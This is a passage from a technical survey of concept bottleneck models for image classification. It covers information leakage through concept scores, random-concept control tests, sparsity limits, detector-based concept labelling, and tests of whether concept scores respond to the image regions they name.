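### Concept embedding models

An ordinary soft bottleneck has to fit any leaked information into one number per concept. Concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, designed for tasks with incomplete concepts, give each concept a vector instead. From the image, the network computes two vectors for every concept, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent". A small scoring layer takes both vectors and estimates the probability p̂ that the concept is present. The model then mixes them:

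$$\hat c = \hat p\, c^{+} + (1-\hat p)\, c^{-}$$

If p̂ is 0.9, the mixture is nine parts c⁺ and one part c⁻. The label predictor receives the mixed vectors for all the concepts. With 112 concepts and 16 numbers per vector, it receives 1,792 numbers, while the user sees 112 probabilities. To correct a concept, the user sets p̂ to 0 or 1, which selects c⁻ or c⁺. During training, the true value replaces p̂ for a random quarter of the concepts, which prepares the model for these corrections.

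The concept loss applies only to p̂, which depends on a single weighted sum of the 32 numbers in the two vectors. The vectors can vary from image to image without affecting that loss, as long as the sum stays the same. In the OR task without c2, for example, the vector for "c1 absent" could be (−1, 0) when c2 is 0 and (−1, 1) when c2 is 1. If the scoring layer uses only the first number, p̂ is perfect in both cases, and the second number gives the label predictor the missing concept. This hint doesn't raise the concept loss, whereas lowering a score from 0.95 to 0.80 to encode a hint in an ordinary bottleneck raises it a little.

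The designers regard this capacity as an advantage. On a generated task whose two concepts don't determine the label, their model was up to 45 points more accurate than ordinary bottlenecks, with similar concept accuracy. On photographs of faces, with six concepts and 256 classes, it beat an unrestricted network by about 5 points. Six yes-or-no concepts have only 64 combinations, so a model limited to their true values couldn't tell all 256 classes apart. The designers also found that the vectors kept gaining information about the image during training, while single-number scores lost some, and they consider this a likely reason for the higher accuracy.

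The designers of concept embedding models argue that the vectors nevertheless stay tied to their concepts, unlike the unnamed units that a hybrid model adds to its bottleneck. To test this, they grouped images by their vectors for a concept and checked whether images in the same group had the same true value for that concept. Concept embedding models did as well as ordinary bottlenecks or better, and hybrid models did worst. The designers also trained a model on 28 bird attributes, then used a linear classifier to predict the other 84 from its vectors. The classifier was right 94.3% of the time, compared with 91.8% for a hybrid model. Correcting concepts also improved their model's accuracy more than that of ordinary bottlenecks.

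On the birds, however, a vector that encoded only the species could pass both of the designers' tests. All photographs of a species share the same attribute labels, so once the groups are fine enough to separate species, all the photographs in a group have the same labels. The species also determines the 84 attributes that the model never saw. Under Parisini and colleagues' definition, a concept's vector leaks if it predicts other concepts better than the concept itself does. The designers observed that, among birds with white wings, the vectors for "white wings" placed birds of the same species close together. Both groups agree that the vectors carry extra information about the answer, but only Parisini and colleagues count it against the model.

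Parisini and colleagues could not apply CTL directly to the vectors. They estimate mutual information from the distances between neighbouring data points, and the bias of such estimates depends on the number of dimensions. Subtracting the estimate for a yes-or-no concept from the estimate for a 16-number vector would mix this bias with the leakage, so they compared the vectors' estimates across models instead. Models whose vectors carried more information about the answer were more accurate, while concept accuracy made no consistent difference.

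They also cite the designers' result that accuracy on the birds stayed essentially the same when training used as few as 10% of the attributes, or about 11. Even the true values of the 22 attributes in the reduced set don't identify every species, although 11 yes-or-no attributes have 2,048 combinations, enough in principle for 200 species. A strict bottleneck with 22 attributes got fewer than half of the birds right. The most plausible explanation for the unchanged accuracy is that the remaining vectors carry the information the missing attributes would have supplied.

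Raising λ lowers the CTL and ICL of the probabilities, as in an ordinary bottleneck, but it also makes each vector carry more information about the other concepts. The label predictor uses these vectors, so anyone who computes the scores from the displayed probabilities would miss the increase in leakage.

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) tested whether the displayed probabilities can account for a model's answers. They trained one linear classifier to predict the species from the probabilities alone and another to predict it from the vectors. They did this for models trained on the majority-vote labels and for models trained on the original annotations of each photograph.

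| Model and training labels | Model's own accuracy | From displayed scores | From vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding, majority-vote | 76.9% | 69.7% | 75.0% |
| Concept embedding, per photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% | 68.6% |
| Ordinary joint, majority-vote | 72.6% | 69.0% | – |
| Ordinary joint, per photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% | – |

Accuracy from the probabilities is 7.2 points below the concept embedding model's own accuracy with majority-vote labels and 15.3 points below it with per-photograph labels. The vectors recover most or all of the difference. The ordinary bottleneck has no vectors to store anything in, but it also has gaps, of 3.6 and 1.0 points. These probably come from replacing its label predictor with a newly trained linear one, so they roughly indicate the method's error. That error could explain about half of the concept embedding model's gap with majority-vote labels,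 but very little of it with per-photograph labels.

### What the scores can miss

CTL examines one score at a time, so it can miss information that exists only in a combination of scores. Suppose the cats and dogs from the earlier example, which all have fur and a tail, get a fur score of 0.95 when facing left and 0.80 when facing right. The tail score is 0.95 for cats facing left and dogs facing right, and 0.80 for the rest. If cats and dogs each face left half the time, neither score alone gives any information about species, so CTL is zero. ICL doesn't detect the leak either, because the two scores are independent. Yet a flexible label predictor can use both scores to identify every animal's species.

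*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* avoids this by measuring all the scores together. Its measure, I(y;ĉ|c), is the information that the scores add about the answer once all the true concepts are known. For the cats and dogs, this is one bit. If the score for c1 reveals the answer to the OR task, its CTL is 0.616 whether or not c2 is also in the concept set. The joint measure, however, falls from half a bit to zero when c2 is included, because the two true concepts already determine the answer. The joint measure is more direct for judging parity, since it shows whether the scores contain information about the answer that the full concept set lacks. CTL is more informative about whether an individual score means what its name suggests.

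The joint measure is harder to estimate because it requires two classifiers, one that predicts the answer from the true concepts and one that also receives the scores. The result depends on the type of classifier, and some estimates were negative, though a quantity of information cannot be. Most of the tests also used generated data with a known amount of leakage.

Both approaches need true concept labels, but even in a well-studied dataset it can be unclear which labels are true. Saralajew and colleagues found that the majority-vote labels for the birds agree with the annotations of individual photographs in only about 82% of cases. If half of the species have an attribute and a model's score for it always matches the majority vote, the score's CTL is zero when measured against the majority-vote labels. If the annotations of individual photographs differ from the vote at random 18% of the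 time, the same score has a CTL of 0.089 when measured against those annotations. Neither figure is fully right, because both sets of labels contain errors.

A rougher test doesn't need true labels. Skirzyński and colleagues replaced a model's concept scores with its own yes-or-no answers, which kept each answer the same but removed the finer differences between scores. With robot concepts labeled by the image-text model CLIP, an ordinary bottleneck lost 11.3 points of accuracy on the robots whose scores they replaced. Some of the loss may have come from the replacement values, which were more extreme than typical scores.

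The same researchers computed CTL and ICL for four designs on the robot benchmark with the narrow concept list, training each design once.

| Design | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Shared encoding (ECBM) | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

Until someone corrects a concept, ECBM predicts the robot's type from its encoding of the image, not from its concepts. Its concept scores therefore hardly leak by these figures. Espinosa Zarlenga would count such a route as leakage and treats the unnamed encoding as part of every concept's representation. A CTL computed from the named scores leaves that encoding out, so a low value is weak evidence against leakage until one has checked that the answer comes from those scores.

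A high value can also mislead, because it measures how much information is present, not how much of it the label predictor uses. Skirzyński and colleagues tested the concept embedding model on robots whose kind of feet was missing from training. They trained a classifier on the model's vectors for some of these robots, and it could tell pointed feet from flat ones in the rest with at least 99% accuracy. A classifier trained on the vectors for robots with familiar feet was only 30% to 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones. The vectors contained the information, but in a form that a label predictor trained on familiar feet could make little use of.

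### Training against leakage

Once leakage is measurable, training can penalise it. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) limits the information that passes from the input to the concept scores, and reports higher accuracy on both classes and concepts. Its evidence for less leakage is a fall in the Oracle Impurity Score and the related Niche Impurity Score, which measures information about a concept in groups of other concepts' scores. But Parisini and colleagues found that the niche score was high for hard bottlenecks and tended to fall as leakage rose, so the reported reductions are weak evidence.

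Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, build CTL itself into the training loss:

$$L_{\text{leak}} = \left[\frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right]^2$$

The square also penalises a score for carrying too little information about the answer. Separately, the researchers replaced the linear label predictor with a Kolmogorov-Arnold layer, which learns a curve for each pair of concept and class and adds up the results. A concept's contribution can then rise and level off, and the curves remain readable. The change would make no difference with strictly yes-or-no concepts, because any two points lie on a straight line.

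Their main test is sorting news articles with photographs into sport, music, food and technology, using 195 concepts. With the new layer, average CTL fell from 0.208 to 0.145, while accuracy hardly changed (98.11% and 98.04% for the two versions). Adding the leakage penalty cut CTL from 0.279 to 0.075, and accuracy fell slightly, from 98.18% to 97.97%. The complete model, with both changes, had a CTL of 0.005. The two comparisons have the same overall mean, which suggests that each averages over runs with and without the other change. If so, the new layer on its own would have left CTL at about 0.28, close to its level with a linear layer, and helped only in combination with the penalty.

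The complete model was 97.7% accurate, compared with 98.5% for the same network without a bottleneck. The difference is only 0.8 points, but the error rate rises by about half, from 1.5% to 2.3%. On a harder task with 15 bird species, the model was 79.3% accurate, compared with 91.3% for the unrestricted network. A larger backbone raised both figures but left a gap of more than ten points. Moreau and colleagues write that their method systematically matches unrestricted models, but it did not do so on the bird task.

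The low CTL on the news articles also needs careful interpretation. An average of 0.005 over 195 concepts adds up to about 1, so the remaining leakage could in principle identify the class. There is no evidence that it does, and Moreau and colleagues report that theirs was the only model in the comparison to benefit consistently from corrected concepts. But the "true" concept values in this test are similarity ratings from CLIP and a text model. The penalty makes the scores' information about the class match that of the ratings, so anything the ratings reveal about the class beyond the named concept does not count as leakage.

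## Replacing the concepts with meaningless ones

Leakage scores compare a model's concept scores with the true values of the concepts. Many recent bottlenecks have no true values, because a language model lists their concepts and an image-text model rates them. Researchers can still check whether the concepts matter by replacing them with meaningless ones, retraining the model and measuring how much accuracy it loses.

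### Concepts without human labels

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) describes two common concept bottleneck designs, LaBo (short for "Language in a Bottle") and Label-free CBM. Both ask a language model which features would help someone recognise each class, then use those features as concepts and score them for each image with CLIP. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce vectors with the same number of dimensions. A concept's score for an image is the cosine of the angle between the concept's vector and the image's vector, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

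LaBo trains only a linear layer from these scores to the classes, so it has to run CLIP on every new image. Label-free CBM trains a linear layer to imitate CLIP's scores from the features of another image network. It then trains a second linear layer, with most weights at zero, to predict the class from the imitated scores.

The language models put some strange concepts on these lists. Debole and colleagues found "a Mohs hardness of 10", a property of diamonds, and "loud, rasping voice" among the bird concepts of Label-free CBM. A photograph can't show a voice, but CLIP still produces a score for the phrase because its text encoder turns any string of letters into a vector. The score varies from image to image, and the label predictor can use that variation whatever the words mean.

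Other evidence also suggests that a list needn't describe the classes. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared lists that a language model wrote for the classes with existing general lists. The general lists gave accuracies 2.3 to 2.9 points higher on four image networks. The paper attributes the difference to spurious and hallucinated associations that language models introduce. The lists may also have differed in length, which matters a great deal in these models.

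### The control test

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* ran the test on ImageNet100 with two nonsense lists, one of words from Wikipedia's article on Roman law, such as "magistrate" and "mancipatio", and the other of 2,500 strings of 5 to 14 random letters, such as "gsankm". With a linear concept encoder, the bottleneck exceeded 85% accuracy with either list, compared with 91.3% for a linear classifier on the same ResNet-50 features. With a non-linear encoder, random strings lowered accuracy by roughly 25 points, and the results varied more between runs.

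If a model with meaningless concepts is as accurate as the original, that doesn't prove the original ignores what its concepts mean, because two models can reach the same accuracy in different ways. If the model with meaningless concepts is less accurate, the original's concept scores may still leak information beyond the concepts themselves.

Part of the 25-point drop may come from having fewer scores, because the real list for ImageNet100 has 4,751 concepts, nearly twice as many as the list of random strings. The model was about 85% accurate with real concepts, so it still classified about 60% of the images correctly with random strings. Guessing among 100 classes would get 1%. Even with the non-linear encoder, a model can reach most of its accuracy without meaningful concepts.

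### Why two linear layers make the concepts irrelevant

Let z be the d features that the backbone produces for an image. A linear concept encoder computes k scores, W_C z + b_C, and a linear label predictor multiplies those scores by W_F and adds b_F. Substituting the first formula into the second gives

$$W_F(W_C z + b_C) + b_F = (W_F W_C)\,z + (W_F b_C + b_F)$$

The right-hand side is one matrix times the features plus one constant vector, which is an ordinary linear classifier.

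Suppose there are two features, z₁ and z₂, and the best score for the class "wolf" is 3z₁ + z₂. The encoder computes "gsankm" as z₁ + z₂ and "qkfns" as z₁ − z₂. If the label predictor gives "gsankm" a weight of 2 and "qkfns" a weight of 1, the result is

$$2(z_1 + z_2) + (z_1 - z_2) = 3z_1 + z_2$$

This is exactly the score for "wolf". Renaming the two concepts to "grey fur" and "pointed ears" would make the explanation more convincing without changing any prediction.

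The label predictor can do this for every class if the concept scores determine all the features, which requires W_C to have d independent rows. With "gsankm" alone, it could produce only multiples of z₁ + z₂.

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes putting a non-linear step inside the concept encoder, and argues that this forces predictions to pass through the concepts. The algebra supports a weaker conclusion. The new encoder first computes hidden units h, setting negative values to zero, and then computes the concept scores as A h + a. The last two layers still collapse:

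$$W_F(A h + a) + b_F = (W_F A)\,h + (W_F a + b_F)$$

The label predictor can therefore still bypass the names, but it now recombines hidden units instead of the original features. These units are trained only to reproduce the concept ratings. When the concepts are random strings, the units probably carry some information that helps distinguish the classes, but less than before, which would explain both the remaining accuracy and the 25-point drop.

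### How many random concepts are enough

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove how well a bottleneck can do if nobody trains its concept encoder at all. They draw every entry of W_C at random from a standard normal distribution. They then take any linear score w·z + b that a classifier might compute from the features, and let the label predictor approximate it as closely as possible from the k random concepts. If the features vary in every direction, the expected squared error satisfies

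$$E(k) \le \begin{cases} \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \dfrac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert^2 & k < d \\ 0 & k \ge d \end{cases}$$

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ_max is the largest variance of the features in any direction.

The proof relies on the k random concepts spanning a k-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional feature space. The label predictor can reproduce the part of w that lies in this subspace. Because the subspace is equally likely to have any orientation, that part contains k/d of ‖w‖² on average. The remaining 1 − k/d is lost, and each unit of lost squared norm adds at most λ_max to the error. Once k reaches d, the concepts span the whole feature space, so the label predictor can reproduce all of w.

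For a backbone with 512 features, the bound shrinks as follows.

| Random concepts | Share of the bound that remains |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 64 | 87.5% |
| 128 | 75% |
| 256 | 50% |
| 384 | 25% |
| 512 or more | 0% |

Published concept lists are often long enough for this to matter. For the bird images, Debole and colleagues count 370 concepts in the original version of Label-free CBM, 723 in VLG-CBM and at least 2,000 in LaBo. With 512 features, 370 random concepts would reduce the bound to 28% of its size, and the longer lists would reduce it to zero.

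Accuracy can recover much sooner than the bound suggests, because a classifier is right whenever the correct class gets the highest score, even if the scores are somewhat off. *Concept Flow Models* tested random dictionary phrases on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using 512 CLIP features. With 64 phrases, the bound has fallen by only an eighth, but an ordinary bottleneck reached 90% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for a linear classifier on the features.

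### Whether the theorem covers the random strings

In the experiment with 2,500 random strings, the researchers didn't use a random encoder but trained one to reproduce ratings from the image-text model SAIL. The theorem therefore may not guarantee a perfect match with the linear classifier, even though the strings outnumber ResNet-50's 2,048 features.

When k is at least d, the proof needs only the condition from the algebra, that W_C has d independent rows, so W_C doesn't have to be random. Whether the trained encoder meets this condition depends on SAIL, which rates a concept by comparing an image vector with a text vector. If these vectors have 1,024 dimensions, for example, all 2,500 ratings are combinations of the same 1,024 numbers. The linear encoder that best reproduces the ratings then has at most 1,024 independent rows, so it can't preserve all 2,048 features. But training might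 stop before it has erased all traces of the encoder's random starting weights, and those traces could preserve more.

The theorem also assumes the label predictor can use any weights, whereas the researchers penalised large weights and pushed many of them to zero, so it doesn't guarantee the result for the random strings. The model can work without this guarantee because telling 100 classes apart requires at most 99 directions in the feature space. An accuracy above 85% means the scores for the random strings kept most of the information in those directions.

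### Screening the list before training

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes using its entropy measure to reject poor concept lists in advance, on the grounds that a good list should have a few concepts that stand out in each image. With SAIL's ratings, real concepts always score better than Roman law terms, but the measure is unreliable with other rating models. Across four rating models and three datasets, the Roman law terms scored better than the real concepts in 4 of the 12 combinations. In one of these, CLIP rated bird photographs and the real concepts were the human-written attributes. The paper warns that users have to judge a concept list separately for each rating model.

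### Limiting how many concepts count

Srivastava and colleagues propose limiting the number of concepts that the label predictor can use for each class. They count the weights that aren't zero and divide by the number of classes, C:

$$\mathrm{NEC} = \frac{\text{number of non-zero weights in } W_F}{C}$$

The number of effective concepts (NEC) is the average number of non-zero weights per class, so a bird model with 200 species and 1,000 non-zero weights has an NEC of 5. The researchers recommend comparing models at an NEC of 5 because a person can check five concepts, and random concepts do much worse when each class can use only a few.

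The table gives accuracy at an NEC of 5. The random concepts come from an untrained encoder. VLG-CBM, the researchers' own design, gets its concept labels from an object detector.

| Dataset and backbone | Random | Label-free CBM | LaBo | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 78.7% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 24.3% | 59.7% |
| Birds, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 42.0% | 60.4% |
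| Birds, network trained on birds | 68.9% | 53.5% | – | 75.8% |

On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the limit distinguishes random concepts from meaningful ones. On the birds, it does not when the backbone has already learned to tell the species apart. Random concepts then reach 68.9%, which is 15 points better than Label-free CBM and only about 8 points below the unrestricted network. The limit restricts how many concepts a class uses, but not which ones, so training can pick a useful combination for each species from the roughly 290 billion ways to choose five concepts out of 512. A claim of parity at an NEC of 5 therefore still needs a random control at the same NEC.

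The limit does make explanations more faithful. Many papers explain a prediction by showing its five most important concepts, even if the model uses hundreds. Srivastava and colleagues tested such explanations on the birds by deleting all but the five largest weights for each species. This changed LaBo's predictions for 81% of the photographs and Label-free CBM's for 49%. For VLG-CBM, which they had trained with the limit, it changed 0.12%.

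De Santis and colleagues object that the limit is too strict for tasks with few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in total, but a single class can need many. A pineapple, for instance, may appear peeled on a plate or growing in a field. They propose the number of contributing concepts (NCC) instead, which multiplies each concept's score by its weight and counts how many of the largest contributions make up 95% of the total.

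For one photograph of a great grey shrike, their model's largest contributions were 4.64 for "black mask across eyes", then 1.75, 1.60, 0.30 and 0.23, and the rest added up to zero. If none of the rest contributed, the total is 8.52. The first three concepts make up 94% of that total, so four are needed to pass 95%.

### Grounding the concepts with an object detector

VLG-CBM replaces CLIP's ratings with detections. A language model lists concepts for each class. Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from a written description, then searches each training image for the concepts listed for its class. If the detector draws a box with enough confidence, the concept counts as present. VLG-CBM drops concepts the detector never finds, including many that nobody could see. At an NEC of 5, the bird model reached 75.8% accuracy, compared with 76.7% for the unrestricted network, so about five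 visible features per species appear to be enough to nearly match it.

De Santis and colleagues found a flaw in the labelling. The detector searches each image only for the concepts listed for that image's class, so the concept labels contain the class label. If "red crest" appears only on the cardinal's list, other birds with red crests never get the label, and an encoder that learns to predict it is learning to recognise cardinals.

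The researchers tested this by replacing every concept with "bird" followed by a random word, as in "bird pizza", while keeping each phrase on its original species' list. The detector still found some of these phrases in the photographs. The model came close to the unrestricted network's accuracy with an NCC of just 1.5. Limiting the number of concepts can't prevent this, because a single score that identifies the species is enough for an accurate prediction.

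They then had the detector search every image for every concept. Accuracy fell substantially for both real and random concepts, and real concepts did only slightly better than random ones when the models used few concepts. With real concepts and an NCC of 5, accuracy was 69.1%, which is 7.6 points below the unrestricted network. The original gap was 0.9 points at an NEC of 5. NCC and NEC aren't identical limits, but the way the detector assigned labels appears to explain most of why accuracy was originally so close to the unrestricted network's.

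Debole and colleagues tested the same designs in another way. They gave every model the concepts that people had labelled in each dataset, so they could compare the model's concept scores with true values. To measure leakage, they ordered the concepts from least to most correlated with the answer. They trained one linear classifier to predict the answer from the true values of the first few concepts, and a second to predict it from the model's scores for the same concepts. They repeated this with more and more concepts and averaged the second classifier's advantage, counting any disadvantage as zero. A result of 1 means the second classifier closed the entire gap between the first classifier and a perfect one.

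The three tasks are finding a red pill shape in computer-generated images, predicting celebrities' gender from CelebA photographs, and identifying birds. The table gives each model's F1 score, followed by its leakage. The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms, and is 1 for a perfect model.

| Model | Shapes: F1, leakage | Faces: F1, leakage | Birds: F1, leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck with human labels | 0.99, 0.18 | 0.95, 0.41 | 0.69, 0.10 |
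| LaBo | 0.76, 0.81 | 0.97, 0.42 | 0.27, 0.01 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.96, 0.64 | 0.99, 0.53 | 0.68, 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52, 0.06 | 0.98, 0.92 | 0.60, 0.02 |

VLG-CBM's leakage is 6% on the shapes but 92% on the faces. The 6% means little because the model did poorly on the shapes task, and Debole and colleagues warn that a model with poor answers will show less leakage by this measure. On the faces, VLG-CBM's answers were almost all correct, even though the detector's labels often disagreed with the human ones. Only 56% of the detector's positive labels were right, and it found 54% of the concepts that were present.

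The low leakage on the birds is also weak evidence. The true attributes already identify the species, so a model's scores can hardly predict it better. LaBo has the same low leakage but gets most species wrong. Among the 25 bird models in the study, the more accurate ones almost always leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The measure may produce some of that correlation, since inaccurate models score low on leakage.

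Debole and colleagues attribute VLG-CBM's better concepts on the birds to accurate detection, with 97% of the positive labels correct. Srivastava and colleagues evaluated the same detector on bird attributes and found only about 72% correct. The figures may differ because the two teams had the detector look for different attributes in each photograph. If it looks only for attributes that the species has, almost every detection will be correct.

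### Splitting the concepts over a tree

*Concept Flow Models* spreads the concepts over a decision tree so that each prediction uses only some of them. The tree groups classes whose CLIP features are similar. On CIFAR-10, it first separates animals from vehicles, then divides the animals further. Each branching point uses its own concepts to estimate the probability of each branch. The probability of a class is the product of the probabilities along its path, apart from a learned correction.

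Random concepts are less useful in this design because each branching point can use only its own. If a flat bottleneck needs about d random concepts to keep the classes separable, a tree with m branching points needs about m times d. With 512 features and four branching points, the tree needs roughly 2,048 concepts instead of 512.

The researchers compared the tree with a flat bottleneck that used the same total number of concepts. The flat model with real concepts is LaBo. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

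| Dataset | Concepts | Flat, random | Flat, real | Tree, random | Tree, real | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.2% | 90.9% | 76.5% | 91.6% | 94.6% |
| Birds | 400 | 52.2% | 65.1% | 47.1% | 65.7% | 71.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 400 | 68.8% | 69.9% | 64.9% | 70.8% | 75.3% |

The tree loses no accuracy with real concepts and makes random phrases somewhat less useful. After subtracting the accuracy expected from guessing, the tree with random phrases still reaches 81% of its accuracy with real concepts on CIFAR-10 and 92% on TinyImageNet. When the researchers gave each branching point as many random phrases as the whole flat model had, the tree did about as well with them as the flat model. The tree therefore makes random phrases less useful only if the number of concepts is kept small.

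Part of the tree's advantage with real concepts may also come from how the researchers chose them. They started with a larger list and used a regression to pick the concepts that best predicted the classes. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 81.3% with real concepts picked at random and 92.3% with selected ones. If the random phrases didn't go through the same selection, most of the 15-point difference between random phrases and selected real concepts comes from selection, and about 5 points come from using real concepts. Real concepts account for more of the difference on the birds, where accuracy rises from 47.1% for random phrases to 57.5% for unselected real concepts and 65.8% for selected ones. A fairer control would select the most useful phrases from a large pool of nonsense.

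### Taking the concepts from the model's own features

De Santis and colleagues take their concepts from the network they want to explain. They train a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the network's internal activity as a few active features from a learned dictionary. They show the language model GPT-4.1 ten images that activate a feature strongly and ten that don't, and it proposes a name. It then marks the named concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images. The researchers train a new concept encoder on those marks, followed by a linear label predictor with few non-zero weights. Since the original network already uses these features, they should be useful for the task and easy to learn.

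At an NCC of 5, the models reached 73.7% on the birds, compared with 76.7% for the unrestricted network, and 72.2% on ImageNet, compared with 76.2%. They outperformed the other bottlenecks in the comparison on both datasets.

In the control test on the birds, the researchers replaced the concept names with random phrases before GPT-4.1 marked the images. Real concepts did better at an NCC of 3 to 5, but random phrases did about as well at 10 or more. The test therefore gives no evidence that the concepts' meaning matters once each prediction can draw on ten of them. The ImageNet model has 2,648 concepts for 2,048 features, so even random concepts could reproduce any linear classifier if the number contributing to each prediction weren't limited. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that the limit doesn't eliminate leakage, since models trained on random words still do far better than chance.

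In a further experiment, the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 with InternVL3.5, an open model whose names were more generic and whose marks were less consistent, but not meaningless. On ImageNet, accuracy at an NCC of 5 fell from 72.2% to 56.8%. On the birds, it fell from 73.7% to 71.4%, and the average over limits from 5 to 30 fell only from 74.2% to 74.0%. De Santis and colleagues suggest that the bird dataset may be more prone to leakage because a model needs less information to distinguish 200 species than ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

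## Checking that a concept responds to what it names

Suppose every training bird with a hooked beak has dark plumage, and no other bird does. An encoder that computes its "hooked beak" score from plumage will match every training label. Leakage measures won't detect the error either, because the score carries the same information about the species as the true concept does. The error appears only when the encoder is tested on a bird that breaks the pattern, such as a pale bird with a hooked beak.

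Leakage is a separate failure. A score can depend on the beak alone and still leak, for instance if its exact value also encodes the beak's length. Espinosa Zarlenga argues for distinguishing the two failures because all neural networks tend to rely on misleading correlations, and blaming leakage for that tendency hides its cause.

### Saliency maps

The early evidence came from saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a score. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* made these maps for the bird models, mainly with integrated gradients, which changes a neutral image step by step into the real photograph and adds up how strongly the score responds to each pixel at each step. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg, although the models had predicted the concepts correctly. Joint and independent models both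 failed this way, so joint training can't be the only cause.

The researchers cautioned that existing saliency methods, including the one they used, may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks. But *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) also found that some bird concepts depended on the whole bird, or on unrelated parts such as the eye.

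The labels may be partly responsible. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) examined models trained on chest X-rays. When all X-rays of a class shared the same concept labels, as in the bird data, the maps for all the concepts were very similar, which suggests that the encoder was recognising only the class.

### Altering the image

A more direct test is to change part of the image and see whether the concept's score changes. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, covered either the region that shows a concept or a region that shows an unrelated concept. If the "tail colour" score depends on the tail, a black patch over the tail should change it a lot, and a patch elsewhere should change it very little.

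They used the bird photographs and a set of everyday scenes in which the concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons. The table shows the average change in a concept's score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Images | Model | Patch on the concept's own region | Patch on an unrelated region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Ordinary bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds | Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Birds | Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |
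| Birds | Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| Scenes | Ordinary bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Scenes | Concept embedding model | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Scenes | Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.024 | 0.008 |

In the bird images, it hardly matters which part the patch covers. The majority-vote labels probably explain this at least in part, since they reward the encoder for inferring a hidden tail's colour from the rest of the bird. The patches' black colour doesn't explain it, since patches in the average colour of the training images gave similar results.

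The ordinary bottleneck does somewhat better on the scene labels, which depend on what is in each image, but covering an object still changes its score by only 0.144 on average. Raman and colleagues recommend concept embedding models and probabilistic bottlenecks as a partial remedy. These models' scores change less when a patch covers something unrelated, but they also barely change when it covers the object itself, so this is weak evidence that the models rely on the right region.

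In another test, Raman and colleagues compared real images that had the same true value for a concept but differed in other ways, and measured the largest difference in the concept's score. This difference was smaller when the training data contained more combinations of concepts. If every red fruit in the data is round, an encoder doesn't have to learn "red" and "round" separately. With half of the available combinations in the training data, the difference was 0.06 on generated images of squares and triangles, and 0.14 on both the birds and the scenes. This test can't separate wrong evidence from leakage, because a leaky score also varies between images with the same true concept.

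Raman and colleagues' harshest test used only the generated images, in which the shape at one position doesn't predict the shape at another. An algorithm changed everything outside a shape's own region to shift that shape's score as far as possible. All the models had perfect concept accuracy, but the scores moved by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers. They call this "locality leakage", though it measures sensitivity to irrelevant pixels, not extra information about the answer. Many of the altered images would never occur in practice, so the patches are better evidence of what a model uses on ordinary photographs. However, the algorithm also found slight changes that moved a score by almost the full range.

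Some newer designs try to tie each concept to a place in the image. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that bottlenecks trained without human concept labels often rely on unrelated regions. Its model learns a typical image feature for each concept, uses that feature to find the relevant region, and predicts the concept from that region. Finding the right region is necessary but not sufficient, since a "hooked beak" score could depend on the beak's colour instead of its shape.

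### Right answers from wrong concepts

A model trained with few or no concept labels can even give a concept an entirely different meaning. Researchers have studied this mainly in neurosymbolic models, in which a neural network predicts the concepts and a fixed logical rule derives the answer from them. These models are usually trained with labels for the answers but not the concepts.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*. A network reads handwritten digits one at a time, and a rule adds two readings. The training data contain just two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that reads every digit correctly gets both sums right, but so does one that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. They call such a solution a reasoning shortcut.

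There are ten ways to choose two digits that add up to 9, counting order, and six ways to choose two that add up to 5. That makes 60 readings that fit the training data, of which 59 are wrong. More sums narrow the choice:

| Sums in the training data | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 | 60 |
| The same, plus 4 + 3 = 7 | 6 |
| The same, plus 4 + 4 = 8 | 1 |

The third sum links the two pairs, so choosing a reading for 4 determines the other three. The fourth fixes the reading for 4.

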